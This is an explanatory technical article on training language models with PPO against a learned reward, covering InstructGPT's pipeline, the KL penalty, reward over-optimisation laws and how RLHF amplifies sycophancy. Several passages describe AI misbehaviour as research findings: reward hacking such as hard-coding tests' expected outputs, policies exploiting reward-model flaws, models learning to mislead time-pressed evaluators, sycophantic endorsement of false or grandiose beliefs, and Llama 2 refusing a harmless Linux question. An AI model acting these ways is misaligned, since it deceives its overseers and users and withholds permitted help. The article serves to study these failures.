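# Over-optimisation, instability and loss of diversity when PPO trains language models on a learned reward

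## How PPO trains a language model against a learned reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and it writes by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. After its first training, on web text, the model only continues the text it is given, so it may follow a question with more questions. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF fits a scoring function to many such comparisons, then adjusts the language model until its answers score well. The best-known early systems made this adjustment with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a general reinforcement-learning algorithm. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues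 (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

The scoring function only approximates what people want, and optimising hard against it can fail in three ways. Over-optimisation means that the score keeps rising after real quality has stopped rising or begun to fall. Instability means abrupt or runaway changes during training, or large differences between runs that differ only in random seed. Loss of diversity means that the model's responses become more alike, either for the same prompt or across different prompts.

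### The three stages

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI set out the three-stage configuration that later work treats as the classic one in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They applied it to GPT-3 models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters and called the results InstructGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still treats the three stages as the canonical recipe.

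Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. About 40 contractors wrote example responses, and the researchers trained GPT-3 on some 13,000 prompts to give those responses higher probability, token by token. The model then answers questions instead of continuing them, but it has learned only by imitating examples.

The second stage fits the reward model, a network that gives a response a single number. It is itself a language model, with the last layer (the one that produces token probabilities) replaced by a layer that produces one score. For its training data, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36 comparisons. The link from scores to comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ for prompt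 $x$ depend on the difference in their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A lead of one point means that the model expects people to prefer the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\bigl(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\bigr)$$

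where $y_w$ is the response that the labeller preferred and $y_l$ the other one. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its title with the textbook, point out, comparisons can only ever pin down differences in reward. Add ten points to every score and the loss does not move. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to fix the zero point by hand, and shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged zero. The scale is another matter: doubling every score would change the predicted probabilities, so the data do determine it.

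To test how well reward models predict human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by labellers in the unseen group. Labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so on this measure the models predicted a labeller's choices almost as well as another labeller would. But the test used responses of the same kind as the training data, so it does not show how accurate the models would be on the responses a policy produces after long training to increase its score.

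PPO is the third stage, and it needs prompts (31,000 in this case) but no new human labels. Reinforcement learning has its own word for the thing under training, the policy, written $\pi$. In RLHF the policy is the language model, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The aim is to find the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\bigl[r_\phi(x,y)\bigr] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\bigr)$$

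The first term is the average score. The second is the KL penalty, a deduction for departing from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the supervised fine-tuned model. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to reduce over-optimisation of the reward model.

### What the KL penalty charges for

KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

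$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms its unit is the nat. It is zero when the two distributions agree everywhere and positive otherwise.

Suppose that only two tokens are possible at one position in a response. The policy gives each of them probability 0.5, while the reference gives the first 0.25 and the second 0.75. If the policy samples the first token, the log ratio is $\log(0.5/0.25) = 0.693$, and the penalty reduces the reward by $\beta \times 0.693$. If it samples the second, the log ratio is $\log(0.5/0.75) = -0.405$, so the reward rises by $\beta \times 0.405$. The policy samples each token half the time, so the average log ratio, which is the KL divergence from the policy to the reference, is 0.144 nats. The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and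 swapping them, so that the reference's probabilities weight the log ratio of reference to policy, gives 0.131 nats.

The log-probability of a whole response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the token-level deductions add up to the deduction for the response. With the $\beta = 0.02$ used in InstructGPT, the deduction is 0.014 points for the first token above, and 0.4 points for a 200-token response with an average log ratio of 0.1 per token. One point of reward offsets a total log ratio of 50 nats. How strict this is depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, so a value of $\beta$ from one project means little in another.

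The exact optimum of the penalised objective is the reference distribution with each response's probability reweighted by $\exp(r_\phi/\beta)$. PPO only moves the policy towards this optimum in small steps, using sampled responses.

### One response through a PPO step

PPO alternates between generating responses with the network and updating the network on those responses. The example here uses one response of three tokens, though real ones run to hundreds, and sets $\beta$ to 0.1 so that the deductions are visible.

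The policy first draws the response, and the software records the probability of each token at the moment of drawing. The policy as it stood at that moment is $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. The reward model then reads the prompt with the finished response and returns one number, say 1.0. PPO credits this score to the last token, because before that there is no complete response to score. The KL deduction, by contrast, falls on every token. With $y_t$ for token number $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it and $T$ for the last position, the reward at each token is

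$$R_t = -\beta \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})} \;+\; \begin{cases} r_\phi(x,y) & \text{if } t=T\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The log ratio of the token actually drawn serves as a sample-based estimate of the divergence, one of several estimators in use.

A single score at the end says little about which tokens earned it. PPO's answer is the critic, also called the value model: a further network that looks at the prompt and the tokens so far and predicts the total of all $R_t$ still to come. Write $V(s_t)$ for its prediction just before token $t$. If the prediction jumps after a token, that token probably helped. The surprise at each token is

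$$\delta_t = R_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and the advantage, the estimate of how much better the token turned out than the critic expected, collects the surprises from that token onwards:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The general formula, called generalised advantage estimation (GAE), also includes a discount that gives distant rewards less weight. InstructGPT used no discount, which is the usual choice in RLHF. The parameter $\lambda$, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how much the estimate relies on the critic. At $\lambda = 1$, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the advantage is the reward that followed minus the critic's prediction. At lower values, the critic's later predictions replace part of the observed reward, which makes the estimate less noisy but more affected by the critic's errors.

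For the three-token response, with invented predictions from the critic and $\lambda = 1$, the numbers come out as follows.

| Token | Log ratio to reference | Reward $R_t$ | Critic $V(s_t)$ | Surprise $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat A_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 | −0.069 | 0.600 | 0.031 | 0.351 |
| 2 | −0.405 | 0.041 | 0.700 | 0.241 | 0.321 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.980 | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.080 |

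The first token has the largest KL penalty, 0.069, because it is already twice as probable under the policy as under the reference. It still ends up with the largest advantage. The response as a whole did better than the critic predicted, and the difference is much larger than the penalty, so PPO will make this token even more probable.

It does so by adjusting the network's parameters $\theta$ to increase the clipped objective of Schulman and colleagues:

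$$\mathbb{E}_t\Bigl[\min\bigl(\rho_t \hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\bigr)\Bigr], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. The first token had probability 0.5 and has a positive advantage, so raising its probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.6, where $\rho_t$ is 1.2. Beyond that point the objective is flat and the token contributes no gradient. If the advantage were negative, lowering the probability would increase the objective until the probability reached 0.4. Because the formula takes a minimum, the gradient vanishes only when the probability has moved too far in the direction the advantage favours. If the probability has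 fallen to 0.3 despite a positive advantage, the full gradient still applies and raises it.

The same phase also updates the critic to reduce the squared error $(V(s_t) - V_t^{\mathrm{targ}})^2$ between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The targets already include the KL deductions, as Lambert notes, so the critic has to predict the penalty as well as the score. Then the policy generates a new batch and the cycle repeats.

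Clipping lets PPO reuse a batch for several gradient steps without ruining the policy. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an approximation to a trust region, the neighbourhood of the old policy within which an update is safe, that needs far less computation than earlier methods. Clipping removes the incentive to move past the region's boundary but doesn't prevent it, because all tokens share the same parameters and an update for one token can push another across. The original evidence for clipping came from seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Training without clipping or any penalty averaged −0.39, clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best alternative with a KL penalty reached 0.74. The networks had only two hidden layers of 64 units each, so the comparison is rather weak evidence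 that 0.2 is the right setting for a language model, though it is good evidence that the step needs some restraint.

### Three policies that are easy to confuse

Two of PPO's safeguards limit how far the policy moves, and they measure the movement from different places.

| Policy | When it changes | What limits departure from it |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_\theta$, the policy under training | at every gradient step | (it is the one that moves) |
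| $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, which wrote the current batch | once per batch | clipping |
| $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the frozen reference | never, in the classic set-up | the KL penalty |

Clipping restrains how much the policy changes with each batch, but it doesn't limit the total change over training. If a token's probability starts at 0.01 and grows by 20% with each batch, always within the clip range, the token becomes nearly certain after about 25 batches. InstructGPT's training ran for 500. Only the KL penalty measures the total departure from the starting model, and enough reward can outweigh it.

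The KL penalty in RLHF is easily confused with one in Schulman and colleagues' 2017 paper, which has the same name and also uses a coefficient called $\beta$ but serves a different purpose. The paper offers its penalty as an alternative to clipping, though it performed worse than clipping in their tests. It measures the distance from $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$, with the two distributions in the opposite order from the RLHF penalty. An automatic rule doubles or halves $\beta$ after each update to keep the step near a target size.

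### The classic settings

InstructGPT's PPO run used 256,000 responses in batches of 512. The researchers divided each batch into eight minibatches and made one pass over it, with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\beta = 0.02$. The reward model and the critic each had 6 billion parameters, whatever the size of the policy, and the critic began as a copy of the reward model. Larger reward models could reach a lower validation loss, but at 175 billion parameters their training was less stable, which made them poor starting points for a critic. They would also have greatly increased the compute needed for PPO, which is already high because PPO uses four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic.

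At these settings, labellers preferred the responses of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. Labellers who had contributed no training data had similar preferences. Optimising against a learned reward can therefore produce answers that people prefer, and the three failures limit how far the optimisation can go and how reliably it works.

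In Ouyang and colleagues' experiments, PPO lowered scores on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. They largely fixed this by mixing in gradients from the original pretraining text, and they trained the models they call InstructGPT this way. They also tried a stronger KL penalty instead, on the 1.3-billion-parameter model with the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference. Even at $\beta = 2$, a hundred times the usual value, the DROP and SQuAD scores did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply when $\beta$ was too large.

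### "KL pressure" and "reward-model coupling"

Explanations of the three failures often use one of these two phrases, and the literature uses both loosely. KL pressure is most useful as a name for the pull of the KL penalty towards the reference policy. This pull is zero at the start of training, when the policy and reference are identical and every log ratio is zero, and it grows as the two move apart. It is easily confused with its opposite, the drift away from the reference that reward optimisation causes. A rising KL divergence on a training chart is a sign of the drift.

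Reward-model coupling is the dependence of the policy and reward model on each other. The reward model guides PPO's updates to the policy, and the policy determines which responses the reward model scores. If a team collects new comparisons from the policy, it also affects which responses the next reward model learns from. In the classic setup, the coupling is mostly one-way during PPO because the reward model stays fixed while the policy changes. Ouyang and colleagues note that one can repeat the reward-model and PPO stages continuously, collecting new comparisons from the current best policy each time. In practice, most of their comparisons came from supervised models and only some from PPO policies, so their reward model learned mainly from the kind of text that the policy would move away from during PPO.

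### Where PPO stands in 2026

PPO with a learned reward is no longer the default for all reinforcement learning on language models. Liu and colleagues call it the dominant method of the early large systems and still an important baseline in open-source work. They list its weaknesses as dependence on the quality of the reward model, sensitivity to the tuning of the KL penalty, and the amount of computing it needs. Its best-known successor is DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic. GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It uses the result as the advantage for every token in that response. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped ratio, and in its standard form it moves the KL penalty from the reward to the loss.

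The larger change is in the reward itself. Much of the recent growth has been in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program or a known answer determines whether a solution to a mathematics or coding problem is correct. Lambert reports that KL penalties have become less common with this shift, and that many reasoning projects switch them off. Developers still use learned rewards for qualities that no program can check. For example, the last stage of training DeepSeek's R1 combined verifiable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. Developers of the leading closed models do not publish their full training recipes, so how widely they use PPO is unknown. Explanations of PPO's behaviour that depend on errors in the critic do not apply to GRPO, but those that depend on a flawed reward model do whenever a learned model supplies the score.

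## Over-optimisation: the reward rises while quality falls

A reward model that predicts about 70% of people's choices is good enough to start training with. PPO then searches for answers that score higher. Some of the increase in reward comes from better answers, and some comes from answers that the reward model overrates. After enough training, any further increase can come entirely from overrated answers.

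An exact definition needs two scores. The proxy reward is the score that PPO optimises. The gold reward is the better measure of quality that the proxy stands in for, such as the verdict of careful human judges. Write $J_{\text{proxy}}(t)$ and $J_{\text{gold}}(t)$ for the averages of the two scores over the policy's responses after $t$ training steps. The policy is over-optimised at step $t$ if, for some earlier step $s$,

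$$J_{\text{proxy}}(t) > J_{\text{proxy}}(s) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{gold}}(t) \le J_{\text{gold}}(s)$$

Over-optimisation occurs when training raises the learned reward, or proxy, between two steps without improving quality. A gap between the proxy and the gold reward, which stands in for true quality, does not alone meet this definition. If the proxy rises by two points while the gold reward rises by one, the proxy has overstated the improvement, but stopping earlier would still have left a worse model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), the best-known measurement of the effect, uses the word more loosely and sometimes treats the size of the gap as the amount of over-optimisation.

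### Overfitting, reward hacking and faulty labels

Over-optimisation resembles overfitting, since in both cases one number improves while another gets worse. Lambert, in the textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, distinguishes them by what the two numbers measure. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. An over-optimised policy has become better at earning the proxy reward, and usually scores highly on new prompts too. Testing on held-out prompts therefore detects overfitting but can miss over-optimisation completely, unless the test also uses a measure other than the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting can also be seen as a special case of over-optimisation, in which the proxy is performance on a finite sample.

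Over-optimisation of a reward model is one form of reward hacking, or specification gaming, which is any behaviour that earns reward in a way the designers did not intend. In over-optimisation, the flaw is in a learned reward, and further optimisation gradually exposes it. Reward hacking can also happen when a program computes the reward. For example, a coding model can write the tests' expected outputs into its program, and it may do so without first getting better at the task.

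Errors in the human labels can also lower quality. If labellers prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, a perfect reward model will learn that preference. PPO can then raise both the proxy reward and the labellers' approval while the answers become less accurate. This counts as over-optimisation if the gold reward measures accuracy, but not if it measures approval. Gao and colleagues measured only the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, not the mismatch between the labels and what people want, and they name this as the main limitation of their work.

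The same distinction matters for a common complaint from 2023 that some chat models had received "too much RLHF". Llama 2's chat model, for example, refused to explain how to kill a Linux process and lectured the user about harming living beings. Lambert considers it inaccurate to blame the training method for such refusals, because the developers' data guidelines also set the balance between safety and usefulness. A model may refuse too much because its training data favoured refusals.

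### A reward model in place of people

Measuring the gold reward with people is expensive. Differences in quality are often small, so each point on a curve needs many comparisons, and fitting a law needs many points. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold reward, and defined its score as the true quality.

The rest of the experiment followed the ordinary pipeline. For a given prompt, the policy generated two responses and the gold model scored both. The response with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred, however small the difference. The researchers made 100,000 such comparisons, kept 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models on the rest. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The researchers dropped two smaller ones that predicted the labels barely better than chance. After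 training, they shifted every reward model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

They optimised the policy, usually a model with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy in two ways. One was PPO, with the KL penalty set to zero except in a separate test of the penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which involves no further training: the starting policy writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. Larger values of $n$ mean more optimisation. The distribution of the selected response differs from the starting policy by a KL divergence that depends only on $n$:

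$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

This is 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$. It grows very slowly with $n$ because every candidate still comes from the starting policy.

One riddle from the experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the process. The proxy reward model in this example had only 12 million parameters.

| $n$ | Selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
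|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | a sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | a bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | a pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The right answer was among the candidates from the tenth onward, but the proxy scored a tornado higher. Gao and colleagues warn that single questions do not follow the clean average trend, and here the gold score recovers at the end. That recovery also exposes a weakness of the method. The gold model judges answers better than the proxy does, but it is still a reward model, and it rates the pothole slightly above the sponge.

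### The two laws

Averaged over many prompts, the gold reward rose and later fell under both methods. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas describe the curves if one plots them against $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-$n$ sampling the average gold reward is

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

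and for PPO it is

$$R_{\text{PPO}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The paper uses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the coefficients $a$ and $b$, neither of which is related to the KL coefficient. The coefficient $a$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $b$ describes how strongly further optimisation reduces that improvement. Both values depend on the method and the reward model.

Setting the slope of the PPO curve to zero gives the peak. The slope is $a - b\log d - b$, so the gold reward is highest at

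$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

It returns to its starting value of zero when $\log d = a/b$. The following numbers use $a = 1$ and $b = 0.3$ and are illustrative, not from an experiment.

| KL (nats) | $d$ | Gold reward under the PPO law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.07 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 2.59 |
| 106 | 10.3 | 3.09 (peak) |
| 300 | 17.3 | 2.50 |
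| 786 | 28.0 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | −1.14 |

The gold reward curve is flat near its peak. Two thirds of the available gain is reached by 10 nats, and most of the remaining distance to the peak adds little. A developer can therefore stop well short of the peak and lose relatively little, which is useful because the gold reward usually can't be observed during training. Under the PPO law, the gold reward falls back to its starting value at $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the KL of the peak, whatever the coefficients. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and the reward falls back to its starting value at four times the peak's KL.

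Small changes in $b$ have a large effect for PPO because $b$ appears in an exponent. In the example, lowering $b$ from 0.3 to 0.25 moves the peak from 106 to 403 nats and raises the best gold reward from 3.1 to 5.0.

The best-of-$n$ law has stronger support than the PPO law. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it then predicted new data up to $n = 60{,}000$ well. For PPO, they fitted the coefficients to the early part of each curve and checked the fit against the later part. This is a weaker test because they had already seen such curves when choosing the formula. The PPO formula also fails close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but alternatives with a finite slope extrapolated worse or needed an extra coefficient. Gao and colleagues mostly used PPO's default settings, and they warn that other settings could give other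 trends.

They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. It eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$, but fits to the early part of the curve underestimated how high it would go. Developers monitor the proxy reward during training, and its steady rise doesn't show when the gold reward starts to fall.

PPO moved much further from the starting policy than best-of-$n$ sampling did for the same improvement. Without a KL penalty, its KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps, since each update starts from the policy produced by the previous one. Some of that movement changes the policy without affecting either the proxy or the gold reward. The same KL divergence therefore reflects different amounts of optimisation under PPO and under another method. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much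 more alike. PPO at first needed a larger proxy gain to reach the same gold reward, but it then reached a higher peak than best-of-$n$ sampling.

### What larger models and more data change

Larger reward models gave higher gold scores. Gao and colleagues trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 comparisons each, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For PPO, they could hold $a$ constant across all sizes and let only $b$ fall as the proxy grew. This suggests that a larger reward model does little for PPO's early progress and mainly delays and softens the decline.

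More data helped too, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted the labels hardly better than chance, which corresponds to a validation loss of 0.693. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating old data helped much less than adding new data. Training once on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, going through the same 2,000 four times gave 0.684, and training once on 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size and amount of data, but they found only weak support for this.

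The size of the policy made surprisingly little difference, though a more capable policy might be expected to find the reward model's mistakes sooner. The 6-billion-parameter policy reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as the 1.2-billion-parameter one, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. It gained less from the optimisation because it started with a higher gold score. Lambert nevertheless lists larger policies among the ways to reduce over-optimisation, arguing that they can raise the reward while staying closer to the starting model. The experiment is partly consistent with this, since the larger policy moved a shorter distance from its starting point in the same number of steps. But the experiment compared only two sizes, both far below those of current systems, so it cannot establish how much a policy's capability matters.

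### Why quality falls instead of levelling off

Explanations of over-optimisation usually begin with Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is too general to predict the shape of the gold reward curve. A measure could stop being informative without doing any damage, and the gold reward would then rise and level off. Gao and colleagues use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, who in 2018 divided Goodhart's law into four forms with different causes.

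The regressional form comes from noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, with both normally distributed. A response with an exceptional proxy score $c$ probably owes some of it to a lucky error. The average gold score of such responses is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=c] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \bigl(c - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\bigr)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

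If the error has half the variance of the gold score, the last factor is two thirds. Responses that score 3 points above average on the proxy are 2 points above average on the gold score, and those 6 points above are 4 points above. The gain in gold score is smaller than the gain in proxy score, but a higher proxy score always means a higher gold score, so noise of this kind can't make the curve turn down. The measured curves do turn down, so either the errors have a different distribution, with more extreme values, or something besides noise is causing the fall.

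Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to the extremal form. A reward model learns from the responses that labellers compared, and optimisation pushes the policy towards responses unlike any of those. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training data, so the reward model learned to score them higher. PPO then produces answers far longer than any in that data, and the extra length wastes the reader's time but still raises the score. In this case the proxy reward rises while the gold reward falls, and the fall has no natural limit. Gao and colleagues had seen policies in other InstructGPT experiments write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

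In the causal form, a feature correlates with quality in the data but doesn't cause it. Well-informed writers may write longer answers, so length predicts quality, but padding an answer adds no information. Optimising for length then wastes effort, and quality should improve less than hoped but not fall, much as it does with noise. In practice this form is hard to separate from the extremal form, because padding that is harmless at 300 words makes an answer worse at 3,000.

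On this reading, the amount by which $a$ falls below the slope of the proxy curve reflects regressional losses, and $b$ mainly reflects extremal losses. The fall in $b$ for larger reward models would then mean that they extrapolate better. This interpretation is plausible, and it fits earlier work by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose toy models produced very similar curves when the proxy ignored some of what people valued. But Gao and colleagues inferred the split between regressional and extremal losses from the shape of the curves. They did not vary noise and unfamiliar responses separately, so their data cannot confirm the interpretation.

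The remaining form, adversarial Goodhart, requires a policy that deliberately manipulates its proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and cautioned that the scaling laws might not hold for models capable of it.

### Evidence from human preferences

The synthetic set-up does not show whether people would see the same decline. The gold and proxy models share an architecture and a pretraining method, so they may also share mistakes. If they do, the measured gold-score curves would understate the loss of quality.

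Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had already observed the effect with human judges in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained models to summarise Reddit posts, optimised them against a reward model to different degrees, and asked labellers to compare the results with reference summaries. People liked the summaries more after light optimisation. With further optimisation, the reward model's predicted approval kept rising while actual approval fell, until its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This is the strongest evidence that the downturn is not just a quirk of synthetic labels, because the gold reward here is human judgement.

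In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used a cheaper test that did not require people to judge the policy's responses. According to Lambert, they split their human comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each part. They used PPO to optimise the policy against the first model and used the second only to score its responses. Both scores rose at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second because the policy had begun to exploit peculiarities of the first model. The divergence shows that over-optimisation has begun, but agreement between the scores would not rule it out. Both models learned from the same pool of labellers, so exploiting any bias the labellers shared would raise both scores and go unnoticed.

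In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) asked people with limited time to judge whether answers to reading-comprehension questions and programming problems were correct, then checked their verdicts against known solutions. After RLHF, the models convinced the evaluators more often without getting more answers right. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025), a theoretical study of how policies react to changes in reward, describes this result as a shift from truthful answers to persuasive but misleading ones that exploit biases in human feedback. Human approval was itself a flawed proxy in this case, so a team that checked its model only by asking such evaluators would have wrongly recorded an improvement.

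### Which traits the reward amplifies

Researchers have recently studied which traits become more common under optimisation, and why, because a curve of average quality does not show what is going wrong in the answers. The best understood of these traits is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated or implied belief even when it is false. It became a public issue in April 2025, when an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model endorse grandiose claims, including one user's statement that they felt like both a god and a prophet.

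Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the condition under which reward optimisation increases such a trait. They start from the exact optimum of the penalised objective, the reference distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if response $y$ agrees with the false belief in prompt $x$, and 0 if it corrects the belief. In the notation with $\beta$ as the KL coefficient, the change in the rate of agreement is

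$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\bigl(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\bigr), \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\bigl[e^{r/\beta}\bigr]$$

A trait becomes more common if it correlates with a large weight $e^{r/\beta}$ among the reference model's responses. Agreement with the false belief can therefore increase without any rule in the reward model that favours it, as long as agreeing responses happen to score better. The effect nearly vanishes if the reference model almost never agrees, because its responses then hardly vary in this trait.

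When optimisation is weak, meaning that $\beta$ is large, agreement increases if agreeing responses have a higher mean reward than correcting ones. Under strong optimisation the highest-scoring responses dominate, and the direction can reverse. Suppose, as an invented example, that the reference model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time. Every correcting response scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 99% score 0 and the other 1% score 3 because they are charmingly written. At $\beta = 1$ the optimal policy agrees only 10% of the time, so training appears to have reduced sycophancy. At $\beta = 0.2$ it agrees 98% of the time, nearly always with a charming answer. The reward function is the same in both cases, so a developer who tested only the lightly optimised policy would wrongly conclude that the strongly optimised one was also less sycophantic than the reference model.

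Shapira and colleagues then trace the difference in reward back to the labels. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response can create it. They average, over these pairs, the log-odds that a labeller prefers the agreeing response. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers exactly and the data are unlimited, a positive average means a higher mean reward for agreement, and a negative average means a lower one. The average can be negative even when labellers favour agreement in most pairs. For example, if they choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where agreeing is dangerous, the average log-odds is slightly below zero because the strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences in the other nine.

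Labellers might favour answers that agree with the user because agreement feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they did not test that case.

To see how common the problem is, they took factual questions from existing benchmarks and added a user's mistaken belief, or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" after the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 responses endorsing the error and 64 correcting it. Public reward models then scored all 128. The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and this rate was similar across reward models. Corrections scored higher on most prompts, so optimising against these reward models should reduce sycophancy on many questions but increase it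 on others.

A second experiment confirmed this with best-of-$n$ sampling. Selecting from more candidates produced more sycophantic answers when the reward favoured agreement and fewer when it favoured correction. The evidence for PPO is weaker. A PPO-trained model was more sycophantic overall than the corresponding supervised fine-tuned model, which fits the theory but doesn't show what caused the difference. In practice, PPO also doesn't reach the exact optimum that the theorem describes. The study does show convincingly that a developer can predict the direction of change for each prompt from scores collected before training.

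This kind of sycophancy comes from the labels. When labellers prefer agreement, a reward model that learns this preference has predicted them correctly, so Shapira and colleagues treat sycophancy as a feature of people's preferences. On their account, even a reward model that fitted the labellers perfectly would keep the bias, so it would not be removed by using larger reward models and more comparisons, which brought improvements for Gao and colleagues.

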